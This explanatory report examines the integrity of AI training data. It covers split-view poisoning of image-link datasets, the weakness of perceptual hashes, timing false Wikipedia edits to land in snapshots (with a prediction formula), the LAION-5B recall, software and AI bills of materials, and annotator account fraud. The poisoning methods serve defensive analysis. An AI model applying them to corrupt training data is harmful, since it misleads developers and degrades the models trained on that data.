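Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions, for which they had the original files from 2018. When they downloaded the images again from the same addresses in 2023, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the original hash. A user who enforced the hashes would have discarded the other 1.8 million, about 62 per cent of the surviving images. Most of these changes were probably harmless, since the search for hijacked domains in the same dataset had found only the advertiser.

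A user downloading the dataset in 2023 loses about an eighth of the original images to dead links without a hash check, and two thirds of them with one. The images that pass the check may also be a skewed sample, since unmaintained sites are the least likely to recompress their pictures, though the researchers did not test this.

This trade-off came up when the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy reviewed the paper, which it accepted for 2024. The programme committee objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing, and so reveals no flaw in any established security mechanism. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked this protection, and that maintainers had a legitimate reason to leave it out. They wrote that LAION made its hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

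The objection is fair as a comment on the attack's novelty, but the reply tells us more about practice because it explains why the problem persisted despite a simple, well-known remedy. Enforcing hashes forces the user of a link dataset to give up most of the data, whereas a package developer loses almost nothing because a registry has no reason to recompress a package.

### Perceptual hashes

A perceptual hash seems to avoid this loss. It is a short value calculated from an image's visible features, such as its pattern of light and dark areas, so a resized or recompressed copy gives the same or a very similar value. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes. A download program could use such hashes to keep the 1.8 million altered Conceptual Captions images that still looked like the originals.

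Perceptual hashes are useful because they tolerate small changes to an image, but this tolerance also makes them easy to attack. With SHA-256, an attacker can't tell which changes to a file would bring its hash closer to a chosen value. With a perceptual hash, a small change to the image usually produces a small change in the hash, so an attacker can gradually adjust the pixels of a poisoned image until its hash matches that of the picture it replaces. Carlini and colleagues cite several demonstrations of such attacks and conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent split-view poisoning.

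Perceptual hashes can still catch accidental changes. If a lapsed domain starts to return advertisements, as one did in Conceptual Captions, the advertisement will almost certainly have a different perceptual hash from the missing photograph. A publisher who offers both perceptual and cryptographic hashes lets users choose between protection from mistakes and protection from attackers, but users who choose protection from attackers still lose most of the data.

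### Edits timed to precede a Wikipedia snapshot

The usefulness of a hash also depends on when someone calculates it. Wikipedia does not allow programs to crawl its live site, but it publishes snapshots, which are complete copies of its articles, and developers train language models on them. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but a false edit that is live when the snapshot program copies the article stays in that snapshot permanently.

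An attacker would therefore like to know when the program will reach a particular article, and Carlini and colleagues found that this is easy to predict. The English snapshots begin on the 1st and 20th of each month and take nearly a day. Several jobs run in parallel, and each works through its share of the articles in numerical order at almost the same speed every time. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the progress of each snapshot as it runs. The prediction is then simple:

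Expected copying time = start of this snapshot + (copying time in the last snapshot − start of the last snapshot)

If the program copied an article five hours into the previous snapshot, it will copy it about five hours into the next one. Wikipedia does not publish when each article was copied, but the researchers could estimate it from the public edit history. The time falls between the last edit that a snapshot includes and the first that it misses, and edits to neighbouring articles narrow the range further. Most of their predictions were within half an hour, in addition to an uncertainty of about 27 minutes in the earlier copying times.

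About 32 per cent of the reversions in their data took more than an hour. They estimated from the two sets of measurements that an attacker could place a false edit in 6.5 per cent of English articles. They repeated the calculation for 35 other languages and found a median of 8.2 per cent and a maximum of 25.3 per cent. Snapshots of smaller Wikipedias tend to be more predictable because they take less time and change less from one to the next.

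The researchers calculated the 6.5 per cent figure without making any edits. Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusive accounts, so nobody could realistically reach that share of the whole encyclopedia. The estimate may be too low for a few chosen articles, because it allows only one attempt per article and an attacker could try several times.

A hash does not help against this attack, because the publisher calculates it after the tampering. If the finished snapshot includes false edits, every user who checks the download against its SHA-256 value will still get a match, and anyone who corrects the false article in their copy will get a mismatch.

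LAION-5B may have a milder version of the same problem. LAION collected its links from web data up to September 2022 and calculated the image hashes in early 2023. If it downloaded the images again to hash them, the hash for any image that an attacker had replaced in the meantime would match the replacement.

Carlini and colleagues propose two timing defences for Wikipedia snapshots. If the snapshot program copied articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place for most of that time. Editors take about two and a half hours on average to detect vandalism, so this would protect roughly 90 per cent of articles from a single edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any reversions that trusted moderators make in that time. This would catch 90 per cent of vandalism, compared with about 50 per cent for a five-minute wait. Like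 a dependency cooldown, it depends on somebody noticing the problem during the wait, and a subtle error in a little-read article may go unnoticed for much longer than a day.

### The recall of LAION-5B

On 19 December 2023 LAION had to withdraw its largest dataset because David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, had found that it contained links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The withdrawal was unrelated to tampering. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* gives his count as 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside parties had validated 1,008.

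In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) compared images with databases of known abuse material using cryptographic hashes and PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash from Microsoft. He also searched for images similar to those already identified and ran automatic classifiers. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers did not view the material themselves. They reported matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed them where it could.

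Perceptual hashes suit this task better than they suit download checks. An investigator wants to find a known image even after somebody has resized it, and can pass a doubtful match to an expert. Nobody reviews the matches in a download check, so a false match lets an attacker's image into the training data.

Verifying the downloads would not have caught the illegal images. As far as anyone knows, they were already at those addresses when LAION built the index, so their hashes would have matched. In the terms used for packages, the data had integrity but not validity. LAION had filtered for such material before publishing the dataset, but the filters missed some of it.

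The hashes did, however, make the clean-up much easier. LAION had calculated them in early 2023 in response to the poisoning paper. During the first half of 2024 it received about 14 million hashes from the Canadian centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that tracks abuse material online, and 3,114 from Thiel. LAION compared these with the hashes of its own images and removed every row that matched, without its staff having to open a link or look at a picture.

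LAION removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 from the Stanford report. It calls this an upper limit on the links to material known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead by then, but the true number could be higher. MD5 and similar functions match only identical files, so LAION would have missed a recompressed copy of a known image unless that copy's own hash was also on one of the lists. Thiel's hashes probably covered some of these copies, because he had used perceptual matching to find them.

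LAION released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, with about 5.5 billion rows. It had also removed links to private information about children that Human Rights Watch had reported, and some 65 million further rows where both an automatic score and keywords in the caption suggested unsafe content. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million rows. Users must now state their affiliation before downloading either version, which should make it easier to contact them if LAION has to withdraw the data again.

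### Old copies and trained models

LAION could stop distributing its index, but it could not delete anything from the computers of people who had already used it. It posted a notice on its website urging them to delete the dataset or remove the suspected material themselves. The Stanford Internet Observatory noted that removal is difficult because an open dataset has no central authority that hosts the actual images.

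Those users were in a worse position than LAION, which held only links. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had the illegal images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. Deleting everything was the safest option, and for eight months nearly the only one, because publishing a list of the offending links would have shown people where to find abuse material. The Stanford report, as quoted by Courthouse News, advised holders to delete their copies or work with intermediaries to clean them.

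The cleaned release offered a safer method, in which a holder compares an old copy with the new index and deletes every image whose row has disappeared. Tens of millions of rows are missing, and almost all of them link to legal images, so the comparison does not reveal which few were illegal. The method works only if the holder kept the web address or original hash of each image. The img2dataset program saves both by default, but an engineer may have dropped them later when combining the images with other data. In that case, the holder has only shrunken images, which cannot be matched to the addresses or the published hashes.

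The same problem extends to datasets derived from LAION-5B. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from the English part of LAION-5B. LAION took down the derivatives it knew about, but someone who holds a private subset under another name cannot tell that the recall applies to it unless they know it came from LAION-5B.

Developers who had trained a model on the images had no comparable remedy, because deleting a picture from the training set does not remove its influence from the model's existing weights. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, unless those models had safety measures. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from the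 model-sharing site Hugging Face the day before LAION released its cleaned dataset. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of unmaintained models.

Copies on other computers kept working. A Partnership on AI (2024) case study of the child-safety organisation Thorn's work, published in November, found that models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular way to generate abuse images in dark-web communities. It is hard to say how much the illegal training images contributed to this. The case study also attributes the problem to training on adult sexual content together with harmless pictures of children, and the Stanford report makes a similar point. A model trained on a dataset with every illegal image removed might therefore still have been dangerous.

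### Link datasets since the recall

Some newer datasets include hashes from the start. *DataComp* (2023) introduced CommonPool, an index of 12.8 billion captioned images, with a column of SHA-256 hashes, which the paper describes as a safeguard against data poisoning. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), an audit of the dataset, also describes a table of addresses, captions and hashes, along with a script that fetches the images. The usual download program checks images against the hashes only if the user turns that option on.

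Some text datasets are also published as lists of links. *RefinedGAW* (2026) covers German academic websites, and users rebuild it by downloading the documents from their original addresses. On 3 August 2026, its developers tried to download 10,000 web pages and 10,000 PDF files chosen from the index. They weighted the samples to represent the whole collection and estimated that 36 per cent of the pages and 40 per cent of the PDFs could still be downloaded. Of the downloaded PDFs, 56 per cent were byte-for-byte identical to the archived file. A user who kept only files with matching hashes would get 23 per cent of the PDFs in the index, a smaller share than the third of Conceptual Captions that passed the same test.

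Other teams check only that each download is complete. *Theia* rebuilds part of Incidents1M with a program that saves each image under a temporary name and gives it its final name only after the whole file has arrived. This keeps out broken files and error pages saved as images. It does not confirm that an image is the one the annotators labelled, which would require a hash from the time of labelling. When a link fails, the program tries another from the remaining 1.7 million until it has 100,000 images. A team that ran it a year later would also get 100,000 images, but some would be different.

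## Bills of materials for software and for datasets

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions, producers and identifiers. It is mainly used to find quickly which products contain a component found to be faulty. Companies needed such lists in March 2026 to find their copies of LiteLLM, and holders of renamed subsets of LAION-5B could have used one to learn that the recall applied to them. In 2026 government agencies published minimum contents for SBOMs and for lists that cover AI systems and their datasets, but the dataset entries are much less useful for this kind of search.

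### The contents of an SBOM

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* sets out 17 data fields, replacing a shorter list from 2021. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it on 29 July 2026 with partner agencies from Europe, Asia and elsewhere.

Nine of the fields describe the SBOM itself, including who created it, when and with which tool, and a digital signature from the SBOM's author. The other eight describe a component: its name, version, producer, identifiers, licence, hash value, hash algorithm and dependency relationships. The author fills in these eight for the product and every component inside it, including the dependencies of its dependencies.

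Someone other than the software's producer can create an SBOM. A buyer, for example, can generate one without the seller's help by running an analysis tool on the finished program. One field therefore records the stage at which the SBOM was generated, because the stage affects what the list can contain. If a project's source code lists "litellm" as a dependency without a version, an SBOM made before the build can't show which version the installer will fetch, whereas one made after the build can.

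CISA asks whoever writes a software bill of materials to state whether a missing detail is unknown to them or deliberately withheld, since a blank could mean either. A buyer might accept that nobody knows who wrote an old component, but ask questions if the seller knows and won't say.

### Looking up a compromised package

Suppose a company sells three products and keeps an SBOM for each. On 24 March it learns of the attack on LiteLLM. The OSV advisory identifies the package as `pkg:pypi/litellm`, and the malicious versions are 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. The company's security tool then works through four steps:

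1. It reads the identifier and the affected versions from the advisory.
2. It searches the component entries of all three SBOMs for that identifier.
3. It compares the version in each matching entry with the affected versions.
4. It lists the products that contain one of them.

| Product | Matching entry in its SBOM | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer chat assistant | `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.6` | Contains LiteLLM, but an unaffected version |
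| Document search | `pkg:pypi/litellm@1.82.8`, as a dependency of a plugin | Affected |
| Payroll program | None | Unaffected, if the SBOM is complete |

The search takes seconds and finds the copy of LiteLLM in the document search product, even though nobody at the company chose to install it there. The result for the payroll program is reliable only if its SBOM is complete. CISA expects recipients to be able to rule out a vulnerability if the SBOM does not list the affected component. An SBOM that omits one plugin therefore gives false reassurance, even if its signature is valid. CISA's minimum elements do not include accuracy checks, but CISA suggests tools that analyse the finished program for unlisted components.

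A lookup can also report products that a vulnerability doesn't affect, because a program may include a component with a flaw in one function and never use that function. Producers can tell customers whether a known vulnerability affects a product by publishing a statement in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) format. Such a statement would rarely justify ignoring LiteLLM 1.82.8, because that release ran its malicious code every time Python started.

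### Two lists of minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published a corresponding list for AI systems on 12 May 2026, the date given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. The cybersecurity agencies of the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It has 50 elements in seven clusters, and one cluster of ten elements describes datasets. The list adds to an ordinary SBOM rather than replacing it, because an AI system is also software.

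Both documents are voluntary guidance, although the EU's Cyber Resilience Act separately requires manufacturers of digital products to supply an SBOM. The table compares CISA's 17 fields with the G7's ten dataset elements.

| What the field records | Software component (CISA) | Dataset (G7) |
|---|---|---|
| The list itself | Author, author signature, list version, timestamp, format name and version, tool name and version, generation context | The same nine fields, in a separate metadata cluster |
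| Name | Component name | Dataset name |
| Identifier | Component identifiers, in a common scheme where possible | Dataset identifier, for example a web address |
| Version | Component version | No element |
| Producer | Component producer | No element, but "the creator" is an example under provenance |
| Hash | Component hash value, for the executable file | Dataset hash, for the dataset file |
| Hash algorithm | Component hash algorithm | No element |
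| Relationships | Component dependency relationship | Dataset dependency relationship: the tools that made or maintain it, and any dataset it derives from |
| Licence | Component licence | Dataset licence |
| Origin and processing | No field | Dataset provenance |
| Intended use | No field | Dataset description |
| Subject and format | No field | Dataset content |
| Statistics | No field | Dataset statistical properties, such as the mean and range |
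| Personal, secret or copyrighted material | No field | Dataset sensitivity |

The dataset list has more descriptive fields but fewer that identify the dataset. If a vendor delivers a batch of labelled emails in March and a corrected batch in April, both called "English spam", the two records have no version to distinguish them. A reader can tell them apart only by their hashes, and needs the files to know which hash belongs to which batch. The list also omits the hash algorithm, which is a smaller problem because a value of 64 hexadecimal digits is probably SHA-256, though other functions produce values of the same length. For models, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group includes a version, a producer, a hash algorithm and a timestamp.

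An ordinary SBOM may omit datasets entirely. CISA's hash field applies to executable files, and its guidance allows authors to leave out files that contain no code. CISA acknowledges that users of AI systems may need further information, such as the descriptions known as data cards, but adds no fields for it.

### What the dataset elements leave open

The G7 list mentions labelling twice, both times as an example. It gives "data labelling steps" as something the provenance element might cover, and labelling tools as software that might go under "dependency relationship". No element records the annotators, their employer, the instructions they followed or the rule for settling disagreements.

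A vendor could therefore complete the provenance element for its spam batch with one sentence: "Emails obtained under commercial agreements, labelled by trained annotators and reviewed before delivery." This covers the data's origin, the collection method and the labelling steps. The sentence would be the same whether the vendor's own staff or an unnamed subcontractor did the work, and whether the reviewers saw every email or one in fifty. It also would not help the customer find the other labels applied by an annotator who had misread the instructions.

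A program can't do much with such a sentence either, because two vendors who followed identical procedures would probably describe them in different words. It can compare version 1.82.8 with a list of bad versions because the versions in every SBOM are in a form that a program can match.

The list also includes one hash per dataset but no manifest, so a mismatch doesn't show which record changed. After the customer's engineers merge the batch with other data, only the dependency relationship entry connects the result to the vendor's original.

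*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, proposes a different set of dataset fields. Allan Friedman led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025. The fields include a version or date, and separate entries for the supplier, from whom the developer obtained the data, and the creator of the original dataset. Separating the two would be useful for labelling, because a customer who buys from one company may receive another company's work. Friedman and Leiserson consider processing history (cleaning, filtering and curation) too poorly defined in 2026 for a basic list, and they don't mention labelling among the dataset fields.

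Friedman and Leiserson also doubt that the G7 list can serve as a minimum, because its elements are explicitly not mandatory and several are open-ended. Friedman told Infosecurity Magazine that he liked many of the clusters but found them hard to measure or to define consistently across organisations. The provenance element is one example. A stricter definition would make records more comparable, but fewer suppliers could complete them, and the G7 agencies had to agree on something developers might adopt.

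### The missing register of defective datasets

The LiteLLM lookup depended on both the company's SBOMs and an OSV advisory that used the same identifier. Neither the CISA document nor the G7 list names a register for datasets comparable to OSV, and there appears to be no public one. The closest element in the G7 list is "vulnerability referencing", which links to databases of known vulnerabilities, but its definition covers only AI models and systems.

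If a vendor discovers that a subcontractor mislabelled newsletters in a batch it has sold to several customers, it can write to those customers, but not to a company that bought a merged dataset from one of them. LAION was in a similar position in 2023, when it could only post a notice on its website and hope that holders of the data would read it.

Even with a register, the lookup would need a shared identifier. The G7 list suggests a web address, which works for a public dataset as long as the files at that address stay the same. A privately commissioned batch has no public address, and the customer may not want competitors to know that it exists.

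Hashes could serve as identifiers instead. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a dataset's integrity reference should let the recipient confirm that the dataset is not identical to one known to be compromised. Somebody would still have to collect and publish the hashes of compromised datasets, and a copy with one row removed would not match. The nearest existing example is the lists of image hashes that child-protection organisations gave LAION. Those lists worked because they identified single images, which usually stay unchanged when somebody copies part of a dataset, and because everyone agreed that the images had to be removed.

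Such agreement is less likely for labels. A package that steals passwords is bad for every user, but customers may differ on whether they want newsletters marked as spam. A register of defective datasets would have to describe each defect and the purposes for which it matters, so entries would be harder to write and much harder to match automatically.

### Datasets in SPDX and CycloneDX

The minimum elements describe what to record but not the file format. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, and OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, introduced CycloneDX.

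SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, added a set of fields for datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how a working group chose them. The group met weekly, with more than 90 participants over about three years, and considered 103 possible fields for models and datasets. It settled on 18 for datasets, six of them required. It chose the required fields partly because projects were likely to have the information already, so developers would be willing to use the format.

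Several of the fields could hold information about a batch of labelled emails:

| SPDX field | Possible entry for the spam batch |
|---|---|
| `originatedBy` | The labelling vendor |
| `packageVersion` | 2, for the corrected delivery |
| `dataCollectionProcess` | Where the emails came from and how annotators labelled them |
| `dataPreprocessing` | Removal of duplicates and attachments |
| `datasetNoise` | A known tendency to mark newsletters as spam |
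| `hasSensitivePersonalInformation` | Yes, because the emails contain names and addresses |

SPDX provides the version that the G7 dataset list omits. SPDX has the same difficulty as the G7 list with labelling, because the annotators and their instructions would have to go into a general description of data collection.

Rajbahadur and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who had not worked on the format and found that it had a place for almost everything these practitioners wanted to record. One engineer at a start-up said that the company usually puts off documentation, which leaves the engineer spending a great deal of time answering questions about undocumented systems. They also tried the format at a large software company, where its fields covered everything on the internal ethics and legal checklists. But for models that the company had obtained from others, automatic collection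 from public sources could fill only 40 per cent of the fields, so someone who knows the answers still has to fill in the rest.

Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) write in *TAIBOM* that CycloneDX represents a dataset as a component of type `data`, with optional hashes and links to outside documents. They consider the format too flat to show that one dataset is part of another, or that a developer used one for training and another for testing.

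Safronov and colleagues are promoting a rival system, and their account of SPDX appears to be out of date, so their criticisms warrant some caution. They state that SPDX lacks fields designed for datasets, but version 3.0 had introduced 18 the year before. The SPDX page they cite dates from 2023. Their criticisms of CycloneDX may also apply to an older version.

### TAIBOM and the detection of poisoned data

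TAIBOM, short for Trusted AI Bill of Materials, comes from researchers at the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds. It adds signatures and explicit links between datasets, code and models:

1. A signed record for each training dataset gives its hash, version, source, licence and time of access.
2. A second record groups the datasets that a developer used together.
3. A third links this group and the training code to the weights that the training produced.
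4. Anyone who later holds the files can recalculate the hashes and compare them with the signed records.

The links extend the SBOM lookup from packages to models. If a dataset turns out to be bad, a developer can follow its record to every model trained on it, provided each training run has a complete record.

Safronov and colleagues also present TAIBOM as a way to assess training data for poisoning. They compare documentation formats and credit only TAIBOM with detecting poisoned data, because it checks signed hashes. The claim is easy to test on the spam batch by varying when and why somebody changes the labels.

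| Event | Does the signed hash match? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder changes labels in the customer's storage, after the vendor signed the file | No | Detected |
| An intruder changes labels on the vendor's server, before the vendor signs the file | Yes | Missed |
| An annotator deliberately marks one company's scam emails as harmless | Yes | Missed |
| The customer corrects newsletters that the vendor had mislabelled | No | Flagged, although the data improved |

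In the second and third events, the vendor signs data that is already poisoned, which is the same problem as a false edit in a Wikipedia snapshot. TAIBOM therefore detects tampering that happens after signing, which is one route to poisoning, but cannot detect data that was already bad when it was signed.

Safronov and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion, writing that "trusted" does not mean "secure" and that the system assumes trustworthy dataset providers and signers. Their more modest claim, that the records help to trace possible poisoning across training runs, is easier to defend. If a spam filter worked in May and lets scams through in June, an engineer can compare the records of the two training runs and see which datasets changed. This narrows the search, but only once someone has noticed that the filter is failing.

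TAIBOM does not yet have a procedure for withdrawing a signature once a dataset proves to be poisoned, and its developers leave this to future work. They also suggest that signers of very large datasets could save time by covering only a sample of the data. If the signed hashes cover a random 1 per cent of the blocks, an intruder who alters one block has a 99 per cent chance of escaping detection, and one who alters ten has about a 90 per cent chance (0.99^10). An intruder who can see which blocks are covered can avoid them.

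### An audit of declared licences

Most fields in these formats contain whatever the author declares. The declared licence is a good test of how accurate these declarations are, because a reviewer can compare it with the terms that the dataset's creators published. A reviewer has no comparable way to check who labelled the data.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for datasets used in fine-tuning, the later stage of training that adapts a language model to follow instructions. It covered 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections. For each dataset, reviewers gathered licence information from its paper and from the websites that hosted or listed it. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given specifically to the data, since many projects license only their code. Where a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest.

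They sorted the results into four categories (commercial use allowed, non-commercial use only, academic use only and unspecified) and compared them with the entries on three websites.

| Website | No licence listed | Same category as the reviewers found | Too permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

After the review, only about 31 per cent of the datasets had no known licence. Many of the others already had licence information, but it was missing from the websites where developers look for data.

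Most of the "too permissive" entries in the last column are omissions, because the detailed counts show that the researchers treated a missing licence as more permissive than a non-commercial one. Entries that did state a licence also contained errors. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The reviewers confirmed 176 of these (38%), found no licence for the data in 164 cases, and found that the other 122 allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Mahari and colleagues attribute many of the errors to contributors who mistook the licence of a project's code for the licence of its data.

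Their count of restricted datasets is debatable. They classed data generated with OpenAI's models as non-commercial because OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models, but they note that these terms may not bind people who obtained the data from someone else.

The figures describe three websites in 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. Practice was already changing by then, as between 50 and 80 per cent of the datasets released before 2022 came without a licence from their creators, compared with 12 per cent of those released in 2023. The confusion between code and data could recur in any format that accepts authors' statements without checking them, and a signature would not prevent it.

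### Adoption of SBOMs for AI in 2026

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), the largest recent measurement, examines what a bill of materials for AI would contain if a program compiled it from public information. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran an OWASP tool on the 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads to generate a CycloneDX bill of materials for each. The tool scores each bill of materials out of 100 by how many fields it could fill, and deducts points if important fields are missing.

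The average score was 54, and no model scored above 69. Even the worst scored 47, because the tool can fill in basic items such as a model's name and type for any repository. The fields that depend on the model's developer were much emptier:

- 73 per cent of the lists gave a licence for the model.
- 39 per cent named any training dataset.
- Practically all had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions had real content. The rest were placeholders.

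The score measures only whether a field is filled in, so the incorrect licences that Mahari and colleagues found would have counted as complete. The 39 per cent figure also overstates how thoroughly datasets are documented, because a model counts if its developer names one dataset, even if the developer used five others, and the name alone provides no hash, version or account of the labelling.

Erfan and colleagues generated these lists themselves, so their results do not show how many companies issue them to customers. Friedman and Leiserson offer only general evidence on that question. They describe practical use as "nascent", although several companies sell tools that create these lists and more than one major contractor claims to keep them internally. They find no broad agreement on what a list must contain, which makes it hard for a customer to ask for one in a contract. The French cybersecurity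 agency ANSSI expects the G7 list to change as the technology develops, according to its announcement of that list, *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026).

The best-known models are likely to have some of the emptiest dataset entries. According to Friedman and Leiserson, many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and its lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson argue that any minimum list should still include these fields, with missing information marked as missing. As a first step, they propose that governments and corporate buyers require suppliers to track the components of their AI systems internally and answer specific questions about them. A buyer could then ask, without seeing the full list, whether a model used a particular vendor's batch, but would have to trust the supplier's answer.

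## Who produced the label, and is it right?

In 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, a labelling vendor that had supplied Google until then. Inc. magazine soon published a report on Scale's work for Google, based on Scale's internal documents and interviews with former contractors. The report describes what happened between Google's specification and the delivery, which outsiders rarely see.

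### Scale AI's work for Google

In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore summarises Inc.'s findings about Bulba Experts, a programme meant to recruit experts in relevant fields to train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded the programme with spam, the documents' term for gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by a chatbot. Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a text. Memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

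Other parts of the story depend on the memories of former contractors. One, who managed a queue of submitted work, said that nobody checked whether contributors held the degrees clients had asked for, and that an internal team once assigned 800 spammers to the queue. Former contractors also said that many spammers were paid for nonsense, and that some returned after being removed by using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

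Scale told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards detected and removed spam before any data went to customers. This is compatible with much of what the documents describe, because they concern work submitted to Scale, which could have received a great deal of spam and filtered out nearly all of it before delivery. But neither the published extracts nor the reply gives the share of bad entries that reached Google, so an outsider cannot tell how well the filtering worked. If the former queue manager is right about the degrees, a statement that experts had done the work would have been partly false even with perfect filtering.

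Bonuses may also have encouraged haste. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* cites Thomas Le Bonniec, who spent two years studying Outlier, Scale's platform for freelancers. Workers told him that Outlier offered $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Someone who worked all 24 hours would have had about seven minutes per task.

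### Sold and shared accounts

A vendor usually identifies an annotator by an account, but people trade these accounts. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* reports that at least 100 Facebook groups sold access to real and fake accounts on labelling platforms. It also reports that Scale's internal documents show the company had struggled for years with fraudulent accounts, duplicate accounts and VPN misuse.

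Differences in pay create much of the demand for other people's accounts. Outlier pays local rates, so the same task earns far more on a German account than on a Kenyan one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes two ways to exploit the gap. A worker in a low-wage country can buy an account registered in a rich one, or the account's owner can hire the worker and split the pay.

Reporters for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, tried to open such an account while posing as a resident of Spain. A man with a Kenyan phone number offered to register with Outlier in the resident's name. He connected through a residential proxy, which sends internet traffic through a household's connection, and entered the reporters' Spanish phone number. The reporters stopped after Outlier texted that number and asked for a photograph of an identity document.

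This scheme gets past the two most common checks in different ways:

- **Identity.** The documents are genuine and belong to a real person who agrees to their use. The check correctly establishes who opened the account, but somebody else does the work.
- **Location.** Platforms can block commercial VPNs because their addresses are well known. A residential proxy uses the address of somebody's home, so its traffic looks like that of a local worker.

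The reporters never obtained a working account. When they paid one seller $100, the seller only demanded another $50. Claims such as one dealer's ten new accounts a day are therefore closer to advertising than to evidence. The reporters also spoke to people who said they did the work. One in Kenya showed them a Canadian account and said its owner gave him half the earnings. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts, so its checks evidently catch some of this activity.

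AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that registered users did their own work. Outlier did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass an identity check and that it monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts when necessary. In complaints filed in October 2026, the privacy group noyb says that Outlier workers must also repeatedly submit videos of their faces without being told why. Repeated checks make it harder to sell an account outright. They are less effective against sharing, because an owner who keeps half the pay has a good reason to appear on camera when asked.

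Excluding whole countries is even cruder. It removes honest annotators along with spammers, and gives anyone who wants to keep annotating a reason to rent a foreign account.

Labels from a shared account can still be correct. The Kenyan worker on the Canadian account said he was experienced in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and he may well have been better at the tasks than the account's owner. But sharing makes errors harder to trace. If five people share an account and one of them labels newsletters as spam, the customer has to recheck the work of all five, and still misses whatever that person did on other accounts.

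### Questions with known answers

Vendors can test annotators' work by mixing in questions whose answers the vendor already knows. Annotators can't tell these questions from the rest, and the vendor removes anyone who gets too many wrong.

Suppose a vendor hides ten such emails among an annotator's tasks, half of them spam, and requires eight correct answers. Someone who guesses at random has a 5.5 per cent chance of passing, while a careful annotator who is right 95 per cent of the time has about a 99 per cent chance. The test separates these two people well and requires only ten extra labels. But if eight of the ten hidden emails were harmless, someone could pass by marking everything "not spam" without reading it.

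The method has some weaknesses. Annotators who talk to one another can share the hidden answers, so the vendor has to keep replacing the test items. The vendor also needs to be sure of the answers, so it tends to choose clear cases, which do not show how an annotator handles difficult ones. If the vendor has misunderstood the specification, it will remove the annotators who followed it correctly. Written demonstrations usually have no single right answer to compare with.

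A more serious problem is that a chatbot can answer most clear questions. An annotator who pastes every email into a chatbot will probably pass the test, and may score higher than a tired annotator who reads them.

### Agreement between annotators

The other common measure of quality is how often two annotators give the same label. The plain percentage can mislead when one label is rare. If two annotators each mark 3 emails in 100 as spam but choose entirely different ones, they still agree on 94 of the 100, even though they never agree that an email is spam.

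Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two annotators who chose different emails agreed 94 per cent of the time, but their kappa is about −0.03.

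The table gives a more typical result for 100 emails, next to the result if both annotators secretly copy the same chatbot.

| Annotator A | Annotator B | Working separately | Copying the same chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Spam | 20 | 30 |
| Spam | Not spam | 10 | 0 |
| Not spam | Spam | 5 | 0 |
| Not spam | Not spam | 65 | 70 |

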